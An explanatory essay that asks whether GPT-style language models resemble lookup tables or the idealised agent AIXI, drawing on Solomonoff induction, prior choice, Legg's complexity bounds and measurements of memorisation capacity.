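# Are GPT-style language models closer to lookup tables or to AIXI?

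## What lookup tables, Solomonoff induction and AIXI are

GPT-style language models are neural networks that read a stretch of text and assign a probability to everything that might come next. Chatbots use those probabilities to build their answers one small piece at a time. People disagree about how such a model can write essays and computer code. One view is that it is an enormous lookup table, which has stored its training text and returns pieces of it. Another is that it roughly approximates an ideal reasoner that weighs every possible explanation of what it has read. The ideal with the fullest mathematical definition is AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and that no computer can run. AIXI makes its predictions using an older method called Solomonoff induction. *Algorithmic Compression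 via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review from Google DeepMind, leans towards the second view, counting today's large sequence models among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far.

### Next-token prediction

A GPT-style model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The list for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 50,000 entries. The model's context is the text it can read at a given moment, including the user's prompt and whatever the model has already written. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token on the list. A separate step then picks one token and adds it to the context, and the process repeats.

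The network's output for a given context depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training determines. During training, the network predicts each token in a large body of text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. Many models are then trained further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so anything a model seems to learn during a conversation has to come through the context.

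The score in training is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A token given probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, a token given probability 1/1,024 has a loss of ten bits, and a token given probability zero has an infinite loss. The losses over a text add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole text. Arithmetic coding turns any next-symbol predictor into a lossless compressor whose compressed files are about as many bits long as the predictor's total loss. Training a language model to predict is therefore the same task as training it to compress.

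### Lookup tables

A lookup table stores input-output pairs. It returns the stored output for any input on its list and has no answer for other inputs. In a lookup table that predicts text, the inputs are contexts, and each row holds the next token or a probability for each possible next token.

The number of rows in such a table grows exponentially with the length of the context. With 50,000 tokens there are 50,000 possible contexts of one token, 2.5 billion of two tokens, and 50,000<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>47</sup>, of ten tokens, which is less than a line of print. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so a complete table for ten-token contexts would need more than 10<sup>35</sup> rows for each weight. GPT-3 reads up to 2,048 tokens at once, and the number of rows for contexts of that length has more than 9,600 digits. The weights can't hold a separate entry for every context, so different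 contexts have to share weights.

This count doesn't settle the matter, because nearly all of those 10<sup>47</sup> contexts are gibberish that nobody will ever type. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 300 billion tokens, so the training text contains at most 300 billion different ten-token strings, fewer than two for each weight. A sparse table, with rows only for strings that occurred in training, would not be vastly larger than the model. It can be identified by testing it on a string that did not occur in training, for which it has nothing to return.

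For decades, language engineers relied on n-gram models, which are close to sparse tables. For n = 3, the model records which tokens followed each pair of tokens in the training text and how often, then turns the counts into probabilities. Most of the 2.5 billion possible pairs never occur. When a pair is missing from the table, the model usually drops the earlier token and looks up the one that remains. This fallback lets it always make a prediction, so it is a little more than a lookup table in the strict sense. But it generalises only by treating all histories that end in the same few tokens as identical. For example, if a story names its murderer on page one, a model with n = 3 can't use that name to predict the text on page two.

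### Mixtures of hypotheses

The other end of the comparison starts from a different idea, which is to keep many explanations in play and let the data sort them. Call any rule that gives probabilities to the next symbol, given the symbols so far, a hypothesis. A Bayesian mixture takes a list of hypotheses μ<sub>1</sub>, μ<sub>2</sub>, … and gives each a positive prior weight w<sub>i</sub>, with weights that sum to at most 1. The probability it assigns to a whole string x is the weighted average

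$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x).$$

The predicted probability of a next symbol is the probability of the string with that symbol added, divided by the probability of the string already seen. This equals the average of the hypotheses' predictions, using updated weights, called the posterior, that rise for hypotheses that have predicted well and fall for the others.

On every individual sequence, the total loss of the mixture exceeds that of any hypothesis i in the list by at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/w<sub>i</sub>) bits. Sterkenburg gives a very short proof in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026). Every term in the sum is non-negative, so ξ(x) is at least w<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>i</sub>(x) for any i, and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the bound. If the true hypothesis had prior weight 1/1,024, not knowing which hypothesis was true would add at most ten bits of loss over the whole sequence,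 however long it is.

A small case shows the machinery at work. Give prior weight 1/16 to the hypothesis "0 and 1 alternate, starting with 0" and 1/2 to the hypothesis "these are tosses of a fair coin", and ignore all others. Now the string 010101 arrives. The first hypothesis gave it probability 1, so its weight times its probability is 1/16. The coin gave it 1/64, which makes 1/128 after the prior. The first figure is eight times the second, so the alternating hypothesis has posterior weight 8/9 and the coin 1/9. The next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9 + (1/9 × 1/2) = 17/18. The belief builds up step by step:

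| Symbols seen | Weight on alternation | Probability that the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| 0 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 010 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0101 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 01010 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 010101 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

Over these six symbols, the mixture loses 3 bits in total. The alternating hypothesis loses none, so the excess is 3 bits, within the guaranteed limit of log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4. If the seventh symbol is a 1, it breaks the pattern and rules out the alternating hypothesis. The mixture's total loss is then about 7.2 bits, compared with 7 for the coin hypothesis. This excess of about 0.2 bits is within the 1 bit allowed by the coin's prior of 1/2.

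A lookup table with a row for every binary string of up to five symbols has no row for 010101, so it makes no prediction for that string, however regular it is. The two-member mixture of alternation and a fair coin can predict the next symbol without having seen the string before, but it predicts well only if one of its hypotheses fits the sequence. If the sequence is 00110011…, the second symbol rules out alternation, and the mixture treats every later symbol as a fair coin flip, even though the pattern is obvious.

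### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed considering every computable hypothesis and basing the prior weights on program length.

Take a fixed universal computer U, the reference machine, on which the resulting prior depends. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. A million ones in a row have low complexity, since a brief program prints them. A typical record of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. Kolmogorov complexity looks only at the shortest program, while Solomonoff's universal distribution counts them all:

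$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ast}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. It includes only minimal programs, so that the same program isn't counted again with unused bits at its end. A ten-bit program adds 1/1,024 to the total, and a twenty-bit program adds about a millionth. Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that the machine's output starts with x when it is fed fair coin flips instead of a program. The shortest program is one of the terms, so M(x) is at least 2<sup>−K(x)</sup>. Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol from M by the same division as any other mixture.

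The guarantee for mixtures carries over, with the complexity of the true source in the place of the prior. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, states Solomonoff's convergence result for binary sequences. If the data come from a computable distribution μ, then, up to an additive constant,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\sum_{x_{<t}}\mu(x_{<t})\bigl(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\;\le\;\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

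The left-hand side adds up, over all positions t, the squared gap between the probability that M gives to a 0 and the true probability, averaged over the histories x<sub><t</sub> that the true source might have produced. Because the sum is finite, the gap must shrink to zero. For a source with a 100-bit program, the right-hand side is about 35. Ignoring the constant, the expected number of positions where the predicted probability is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, even in an endless sequence. The source must be computable, but it doesn't have to be known in advance.

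Sterkenburg doubts that M's preference for sequences with short programs explains its convergence, though many writers present the result as a vindication of Occam's razor on that basis. The proof uses only the fact that M gives every hypothesis in the class some positive weight, and the same family of predictors can be written in other ways, in which program length no longer has this clear meaning. If he is right, a language model that prefers simple continuations resembles Solomonoff induction in a way that may not matter much for the guarantee. The important similarity would be in how many hypotheses the model can represent.

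### AIXI

Solomonoff induction watches a sequence go by. AIXI also acts. It lives in cycles: in cycle k it performs an action a<sub>k</sub>, and the environment returns an observation o<sub>k</sub> and a reward r<sub>k</sub>, which is a number. In chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

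$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be the environment, which takes in the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum is over the programs that would produce one particular sequence of events, from the first cycle to the last, and weights each by 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, as in M. That sequence includes what has already happened, so programs that contradict the agent's experience contribute nothing.

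The square bracket contains the total reward from the present cycle k to the horizon m, the last cycle the agent considers. The alternating sums and maxima in front of it represent the agent's planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might send back, and each maximum selects the best action given the information the agent would have by then. The calculation works backwards from cycle m to the present. The arg max at the front returns the first action of the best plan. In the next cycle, the agent repeats the calculation with one more observation.

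*From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AIXI's formula is meaningful only with a computable environment, the universal prior, and either a horizon or a way to discount later rewards. AIXI has no separate rule for exploring, because an action that gains information already scores higher if that information would raise the expected total reward.

Tiger, a toy problem used as a test in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009), shows how prediction and planning differ. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. Listening gives −1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Suppose the agent has already learned these rules and thinks each door is equally likely to hide the tiger. Opening a door immediately is then worth −45 on average. After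 one listen, opening the door more likely to hide the gold is worth −6.5. After two listens that agree, the probability of having the right door rises to 0.97, and opening it is worth about +6.7. Prediction supplies the 0.97, but deciding to listen twice before opening a door also requires the rewards and a search over sequences of actions.

AIXI's formula has two parts, prediction and the search for reward, and a system can be close to AIXI in one and far from it in the other. A conventional chess program searches deeply, but its programmers wrote in the rules of its world and it can't learn a different one. A network that predicts text very well may not search for reward at all. Evidence about how closely a language model matches AIXI in prediction therefore isn't enough to tell how closely it matches in search.

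The theory is also weaker for acting than for prediction. Hutter (2003) notes that no agent can have a guarantee as strong as the one for prediction. This is because a wrong action can permanently cut off reward, whereas a wrong prediction doesn't change the sequence. For AIXI, he proves only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in some.

### Why no computer can run them

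No computable predictor can eventually succeed on every computable sequence, by an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running it and, at each step, choosing a symbol to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, so it never learns the sequence, while a program that follows the same procedure predicts it with no loss.

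Solomonoff's theory, in the rigorous form that Leonid Levin later gave it, avoids part of this problem by widening the class of hypotheses to include programs that print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more. No general method can tell in advance which programs will do this. With them included, the probabilities of the two possible continuations of a string may add up to less than the probability of the string itself, and one can only approximate these probabilities from below. M belongs to this wider class, so the argument above does not exclude it. But each of M's predictions is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg proves that these predictions cannot be approximated even from below. There is a procedure whose guesses eventually converge to the right answer, but it never shows how far off the current guess is. Anyone who wants a forecast must therefore decide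 when to stop, and if they use a computable rule to decide, the forecasts are those of a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies again.

Hutter holds that, computational issues aside, the problem of sequence prediction has a universal solution. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, since a rule nobody can follow is hardly a method. The argument behind this disagreement matters more for the comparison with language models than the disagreement itself. Every GPT-style model is a computable predictor, and for each one a mechanical recipe (run the model, write down the token it gave the lowest probability, repeat) generates a text on which it fails forever. No amount of training makes such a model into Solomonoff induction, so the comparison can only be one of degree.

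AIXI is incomputable because its predictor is, as Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues note in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. Its planning half would be computable given a computable model of the world and a finite horizon, but it would still need a lot of computation. The version of noughts and crosses on which Veness and colleagues tested their agent has 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations. A blind search nine moves ahead therefore has about 10<sup>47</sup> branches, which happens to match the number of rows in the ten-token lookup table.

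### Computable relatives

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes agents like AIXI by their possible actions, observations and rewards, their horizon, a set of candidate programs, and a prior over those programs. AIXI uses the largest possible set of programs, with a prior over all of them. Restricting the set and the prior can give a computable agent.

Hutter's own computable version of AIXI is AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will receive. Before the agent starts, it searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs it can prove never overestimate their reward. In every cycle, it runs all the remaining programs and performs the action with the highest estimate. Measured by these provable estimates, AIXItl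 is at least as good as any program within the limits. Each cycle takes on the order of 2<sup>l</sup> times t steps, so even a limit of 100 bits means about 10<sup>30</sup> program runs. The proof requirement is another limitation. Hutter concedes that a program may act well but have no short proof that it never overestimates its reward. AIXItl would probably reject a trained neural network for this reason.

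MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent of Veness and colleagues, gives up much more generality to run on an ordinary computer. It replaces both halves of AIXI, planning and prediction. To plan, it samples possible futures; in the experiments it ran 500 simulations per decision, each between 2 and 12 cycles deep. To predict, it uses context-tree weighting, which researchers also use as a benchmark for neural predictors. The hypotheses are suffix trees. A suffix tree uses the last few bits of history to find a matching entry, then predicts from how often a 0 or a 1 has followed those bits before. If a zeros and b ones have followed them, the next bit is a 1 with probability (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). Context-tree weighting is an exact Bayesian mixture over all such trees up to a maximum depth D, with smaller trees weighted more. Computing this mixture naively takes time on the order of 2 to the power 2<sup>D</sup>,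 but the algorithm gets the same answer in about D steps per bit.

The agent had to learn nine small problems by trial and error, without being given the rules. They included Tiger, a three-card form of poker, and a Pacman game in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. Its results equalled or beat those of two rival learning agents on these problems, though its developers had to write one of the rivals themselves from an incomplete description. They also had to add random exploratory moves to the agent. AIXI needs none, but this agent looked only a few cycles ahead, so the benefit of finding something out often came too late to count in its plans.

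A single suffix tree is a lookup table for short contexts, much like an n-gram model, except that its entries keep changing as new data come in. The best-known working approximation to AIXI is therefore a weighted average of lookup tables with a planner on top. It differs from an n-gram model in that it averages over tables of many shapes, but it too cannot use anything further back than its context depth, which was between 32 and 96 bits in these experiments.

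## Choosing the scale on which the two are compared

A common answer is that language models lie somewhere between lookup tables and AIXI. The argument for it usually stays informal, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A lookup table has no answer for an input that is not on its list.
2. Language models give good answers to many inputs that never occurred in their training text.
3. AIXI learns any computable regularity in its experience, and it needs little data to do so.
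4. Language models learn some computable regularities, miss others, and need far more data.
5. Therefore, language models lie between lookup tables and AIXI.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that a language model isn't a lookup table, and premises 3 and 4 imply that it isn't AIXI. This doesn't show that it lies between them. Madrid, for example, is neither Paris nor Berlin, and it isn't between them. To show that a language model lies between the other two, the argument would have to give a scale that puts all three in order, which it doesn't. It also doesn't give distances on that scale, which it would need to show which of the two the model is closer to.

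Premise 3 also needs a correction, because it is true of Solomonoff induction but not of AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never tries. It can miss a regularity forever if it never takes the action that would reveal it.

### Where people have placed language models

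Soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, people began asking whether it counted as an approximation of AIXI. One doubt was that AIXI considers hypotheses about what it has read and derives continuations from them, while GPT-3 produces continuations directly.

This difference may matter less than it seems. Take again the mixture of an alternating sequence and a fair coin, with prior weights of 1/16 and 1/2. After n symbols that fit the alternating pattern, the mixture's probability that the pattern continues is (2<sup>n</sup> + 4)/(2<sup>n</sup> + 8). Once the pattern breaks, the probability of each symbol is 1/2 from then on. A device that counts symbols and applies these rules makes exactly the same predictions, though it stores no hypotheses and updates no weights. This is an example of amortised inference, in which the hard work is done in advance and a quick calculation then gives the result.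 Some people think language models work like this, with training as the advance work. They also describe a range from hard-wired reflexes to hours of explicit deliberation, along which an agent can move depending on how much time it has. A single pass through a network would then be near the reflex end, and a model that writes out pages of reasoning before answering would be closer to deliberation.

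Another view is that language models approximate only the predictive half of AIXI, with something like Solomonoff induction for internet text and a penalty on slow programs. On this view, they don't approximate AIXI as a whole, because it also explores, searches and decides. For example, a system that only predicts human records would probably not learn from pre-2014 games how to beat AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated leading Go professionals. This objection is weaker against models that are later trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards results.

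Nearer the lookup-table end of the scale, the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes a language model as a store of knowledge and programs that can interpolate between its entries, with the prompt as an address. Critics of the phrase "just a lookup table" accept that models map inputs to outputs and often rely on memorisation. They object to the word "just" because it suggests conclusions that don't follow, such as that a model can't learn a general rule.

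Calling a language model a lookup table is informative only as a claim about what it stores and which inputs it must have seen. If the phrase means only that some table could reproduce the model's outputs, it is trivially true. A model with fixed weights and a finite context gives one set of probabilities for each possible context, so some enormous table matches it on every input. A table with 10<sup>16</sup> rows also matches a circuit that adds two eight-digit numbers, even though the circuit does not look up its sums.

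Other writers place the same model at several points on the scale. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says in its textbook that how closely a model resembles a lookup table varies by domain. A model's internal representations of colour words form the correct colour circle, while GPT-2's factual associations look more like table entries. *Quick thoughts on language models* uses a scale of "learned causal structure". GPT-4's poor play at noughts and crosses is evidence for a low position on that scale, and its ability to write unfamiliar code is evidence for a higher one.

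### Five scales that give different orders

These views rely on at least five different properties: the range of rules a system can learn to predict given enough data, how much data it needs, how much computation it spends on each prediction, how well it retains what it has learned, and the quality of its actions, measured by reward.

| | Lookup table | n-gram model | Context-tree weighting | Language model | AIXI |
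|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Only the listed inputs | Rules that use the last n − 1 tokens | Rules that use the last D bits | Many rules that use distant text | Every computable rule, if its actions reveal it |
| Data | Every input | Every relevant short context | The same, but less where very short contexts are enough | Billions of tokens in training, sometimes a few examples in the context | Little, if the rule has a short program |
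| Computation | One lookup | A few lookups | About D steps per bit | About 350 billion operations per token for GPT-3 | More than any finite amount |
| Retention | Keeps its rows, adds none | Keeps its counts, adds none | Keeps its counts and adds to them | Keeps its weights, loses what leaves the context | Keeps its whole history |
| Action | As good as its entries | None without a planner | None without a planner | Varies with the task | Best by its own prior |

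On range, the order is roughly what the argument assumes, but a language model doesn't beat context-tree weighting on every source. Suppose a random list assigns a next bit to each of the 1,048,576 possible strings of twenty bits, and a source follows this list 90% of the time. Context-tree weighting with a depth of twenty or more can learn the list once it has seen each string often enough. GPT-3 can't learn it while its weights are fixed, because its context is too short to hold the list. A longer context would raise this limit but not remove it.

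To compare how much data each method needs, consider a source that repeatedly produces twenty coin tosses followed by a bit that is 1 if the number of heads is odd. A lookup table for the final bit needs all 1,048,576 rows, because changing any toss changes the answer. An n-gram model or a context tree does no better, since any nineteen of the tosses give no information about the answer. Solomonoff induction needs much less data. If the source has a 200-bit program, its excess loss is at most about 200 bits, however many rounds there are. A language model's position depends on what counts as its data. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which puts it near the lookup table, but it can sometimes pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, so counting only the prompt may put it much nearer Solomonoff induction.

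The five systems can be ordered by how much computation they use, but the distances between them are useless for this comparison. GPT-3 performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, while AIXI needs infinitely many operations. Any machine we could build is therefore closer to the lookup table on this scale, however intelligent it is.

Ranking the systems by retention breaks the order, because a language model then falls below lookup tables, AIXI and context-tree weighting. It loses whatever it learned from a conversation once the text leaves its context, while a table keeps every row and AIXI keeps its whole history.

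Ranking the two by how well they act gives no fixed order either. Complete tables of perfect play exist for chess positions with up to seven pieces, and no agent can play those positions better. Leike and Hutter prove something similar for all computable environments together. They use a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's discounted reward over these environments, weighted by the universal prior. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, the rewards after step 459 carry less than 1% of the total weight. A table of AIXI's actions for the first 459 steps therefore scores within 0.01 of AIXI on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with two possible observations per step, the table would need about 10<sup>138</sup> rows, and nobody could compute the entries. But such a table exists, so a high score alone can't distinguish a lookup table from AIXI.

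There is no theory for how to weigh these five scales against each other. Log loss at least has a unit, the bit, so we can measure how far apart two predictors are on a given text. We can use it to measure distance from the ideal only if the ideal is well defined.

### A lookup table inside the ideal predictor

Solomonoff induction weights programs by their length on a reference machine, and someone has to choose the machine. Take any lookup table T for predicting bits, and let it give each next bit a probability of 1/2 when the context isn't listed. Now build a machine that reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 1, the machine generates output with T's probabilities. If it is 0, the machine runs the rest as a program for the original machine U. This new machine is also universal, and its universal distribution is

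$$M'(x)=\tfrac12\,T(x)+\tfrac12\,M(x).$$

The table has a one-bit program, so it starts with a weight of at least 1/2. (Longer programs for U may compute the same table, which would add to its weight.)

A passive predictor recovers from this quickly. Its total loss on any sequence is at most one bit more than M's, by the guarantee for mixtures. If the other programs together give each actual bit a probability close to 1, while the table gives it 1/2, then the odds on the table fall from even to about 1 in 1,000 after ten bits.

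The extra loss can be much larger on other machines. If a machine needs a million extra bits to run U's programs, the guarantee allows a loss up to a million bits higher. Sterkenburg notes that if we choose the machines after seeing a sequence, the ratio between the probabilities they give it can be anything. On data from a computable source, the predictions from any two universal machines converge with probability 1, but on some individual sequences they never converge.

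### Why AIXI may not recover

AIXI's actions affect which data it sees, and this removes the protection. Leike and Hutter show it with what they call the dogmatic prior. Choose any computable policy π, such as one that takes its actions from a lookup table. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments, with rewards between 0 and 1. Then define a false environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. The new prior is

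$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where ε is a small positive number. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is as legitimate a universal prior as the original.

Suppose AIXI can press one of two buttons. The left one has given a reward of 0.02 every time, and the right one, which AIXI has never pressed, would give 1 every time. Let π be "always press left" and ε be 0.01. The false environment ν, in which pressing right ends all reward, has a weight of 1/1.01, or about 99%. Pressing right is therefore worth at most 0.0099 under the whole mixture, while pressing left is worth about 0.02, so AIXI presses left. As long as it does, it never tests the false claim about the right button, so ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes and their relative weights never change.

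Such an agent can still be an excellent predictor, since its estimate of the reward from its own policy converges to the true value. Leike and Hutter consider a task that gives a reward of 1 for every correctly predicted bit. If π gets every third bit right, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. They note that the agent succeeds if it looks only one step ahead, because later punishment then can't affect its choices.

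For any computable policy and any margin, however small, there is a reference machine on which AIXI scores within that margin of the policy in every environment. So for any given lookup table, some machine makes AIXI practically equivalent to it. AIXI's top score for intelligence doesn't reliably distinguish it from a lookup table, because that score is measured with AIXI's own prior. With another machine's prior, AIXI's score can be close to the minimum, while the score of a policy that does nothing can be close to the maximum.

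Hutter proved that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. This doesn't help either, because Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property. For any two policies that differ, there is a computable environment that, after they first act differently, always rewards the first and never the second.

Allowing only natural reference machines might solve the problem, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of one. Requiring that the new machine can run the old one's programs with few extra bits doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior, because Leike and Hutter calculate that it needs at most 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. A passive predictor would lose fewer than 8 bits in total from the change of prior, while the agent with two buttons would lose almost all its reward.

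Adding exploration works better. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability given by its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. The earlier method BayesExp eventually acts optimally on average with any reference machine, but only by taking actions that it expects to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where rewards are low and the best available action is easy to find. An agent that explores in these ways is no longer AIXI as Hutter defined it.

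### Solomonoff induction as a gold standard

The prediction half of the comparison is better supported, though Sterkenburg doubts that the support is sufficient. Defenders of Solomonoff induction often call it a gold standard, an ideal that nobody can run but that practical methods can approach. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss it in these terms in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) treats its incomputability as desirable, because it comes with completeness. Putnam's argument supports part of this, since no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. The usual way to approximate the ideal is to limit the length and running time of programs and then raise the limits. *Learning Universal Predictors* also counts context-tree weighting as an approximation.

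Sterkenburg objects that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on some reference machine with some limits. For example, if we allow only one-bit programs on the machine with the built-in table, the approximation is the lookup table itself. So saying only that language models approximate Solomonoff induction doesn't distinguish them from lookup tables.

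He thinks the ideal gives researchers little advice beyond including as many hypotheses as possible. They can't use it to determine which approximation will predict better on their data, and every computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. Neth makes a related point in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). If defenders answer the worry about reference machines by saying that they all agree in the long run, they can't also answer the worry about computability by pointing to approximations, because approximations don't share this long-run behaviour.

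Sterkenburg applies his criticism to an experiment on neural networks by Mingard and colleagues (2025). They repeatedly chose a simple network's weights at random and recorded which function of yes-or-no inputs the network computed. Functions with short descriptions came up far more often, roughly in proportion to 2^(−description length). This resembles Solomonoff's prior, except that Mingard and colleagues measured length with a standard compression method, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. Sterkenburg accepts that the bias is interesting, but thinks it is more useful to ask which data it suits than to treat it as a stand-in for a universal prior.

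The best reply is to choose the machine before looking at the predictor, and to use a lot of data. Suppose two ordinary programming languages can each run the other's programs using a one-megabyte translator, or about 8 million bits. The total losses of the versions of Solomonoff induction based on these languages then differ by at most 8 million bits on any text. Over GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, this is less than 0.00003 bits per token, so the choice of language hardly matters. But over a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the same bound is about 3,900 bits per token, which is too loose to be useful.

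"Closer to Solomonoff induction" can therefore have a clear meaning for a whole training corpus, even though nobody can compute the ideal's loss to measure how far a model is from it. The phrase means little for a single conversation until someone specifies a prior. This reply doesn't work for AIXI, because a change of 7 bits can be enough to ruin the agent.

### Why a predictor with a wide range has to be large

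A theorem in Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) undermines the inference that a language model is a lookup table because it is large. That inference assumes that a system that had found general rules would need less storage. Legg considers predictors that guess the next bit outright instead of assigning it a probability. Such a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. A predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

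The proof adds a count of bits to Putnam's argument. If a predictor has a complexity of 1,000 bits, a program that runs it and prints the opposite of each guess might need another 50 bits. So a 1,000-bit predictor can't learn all sequences of complexity up to 1,050 bits. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n, even with unlimited time and data.

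A predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough to learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits. Most of its length encodes the number of programs of up to n bits that produce an endless sequence. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have produced enough output, then predicts with one that matches the data so far. A large predictor is necessary only for learning every sequence up to a given complexity, and a much shorter one may learn a particular complex sequence. For example, a million random bits repeated forever have high complexity, but a short predictor that looks for repetition will learn them.

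How much Legg's theorem limits a language model depends on whether we treat the training code or the trained model as the predictor. The code that sets up and trains a network is short, so as a learner starting from nothing it must fail to predict some fairly simple sequences. The trained model's description can also include much of what it learned from its training text. GPT-3's weights take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each, so the theorem leaves room for it to learn a much wider range of things from its context. The theorem doesn't show that GPT-3 does so, since a table of random entries is also very complex but can't learn anything.

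Legg shows an important exception, in which one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first n bits in fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps, once n is large enough. This covers any sequence we could realistically generate. But the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2<sup>n+1</sup> steps, so one prediction after 100 bits takes more than 10<sup>60</sup> steps, an impossible amount of computation. If we limit running time as well as length, the original argument applies again, because reversing a guess takes almost no time. A predictor that is both short and fast will fail on some sequence that a program almost as short and fast can generate.

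Legg also proves that for large enough n, no proof in a given formal system can show that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even when the predictor does learn them all. He estimates this limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. He concludes that, beyond some point, very general predictors have to be developed mainly by experiment.

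## Testing whether stored text explains the output

A model can be large because it holds a lot of text or a lot of rules, and Legg's theorem doesn't determine which. Someone who calls a language model a lookup table may mean one of two things. The literal-table claim is that the model stores strings from its training text and can continue only those. The smoothing claim is that it stores many examples and answers a new input by blending the answers to the most similar ones. The alternative to both is the procedure claim, that the weights encode steps for working out an answer, and that these steps also work on inputs unlike any in training.

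Different results count against each claim. A good prediction for a string that never occurred in training refutes the literal-table claim for that string. A correct answer counts against the smoothing claim when the most similar stored cases have different answers. For example, if the answer depends on whether twenty coin tosses contain an odd number of heads, a string's twenty nearest neighbours, which each differ from it by one toss, all have the opposite answer, so a system that blends them will be wrong. If the procedure claim is right, accuracy should be similar on familiar and unfamiliar cases that need the same steps, so a steep drop on the unfamiliar ones counts against it.

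One model can fit all three descriptions on different inputs. It might reproduce a famous poem it has memorized, predict the next word of an email from similar emails, and add two numbers by a rule. It is therefore more useful to measure how much of the model's output each description explains.

### How much text the weights can hold

A model can give a correct answer without having stored it. A model that completes "the capital of France is" may have memorized that sentence, or it may have learned the fact from other sentences. *How much can language models memorize?* separates what a model contains about a particular dataset from what it contains about the process that generated the data. To measure total capacity, its experiments use random sequences, which have no pattern to learn, so any success in predicting them has to come from storage.

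Suppose a model's vocabulary has 1,024 tokens and a training string consists of 50 tokens drawn from it at random. A model with no memory of the string has a loss of 10 bits per token, or 500 bits in total. If its loss after training is only 20 bits, it has stored 480 bits about the string. The total stored across all training strings stops rising once there are enough strings to fill the model. In a study that trained hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights, this limit was about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models. As the datasets grew, the models memorised until they were full, then kept less about individual texts and began to generalise.

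At this rate, 70 billion weights can hold 252 billion bits, or about 32 GB. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B, a model of this size released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, the training text comes to 60 terabytes, roughly 1,900 times the model's capacity. This comparison somewhat understates how much of the text the model could store, because text is easy to compress. Good language models compress English Wikipedia to about 9% of its size, which is about 3 bits per token. Compressed this well, the training text would take about 45 trillion bits, and the model could hold a little over half a percent of it.

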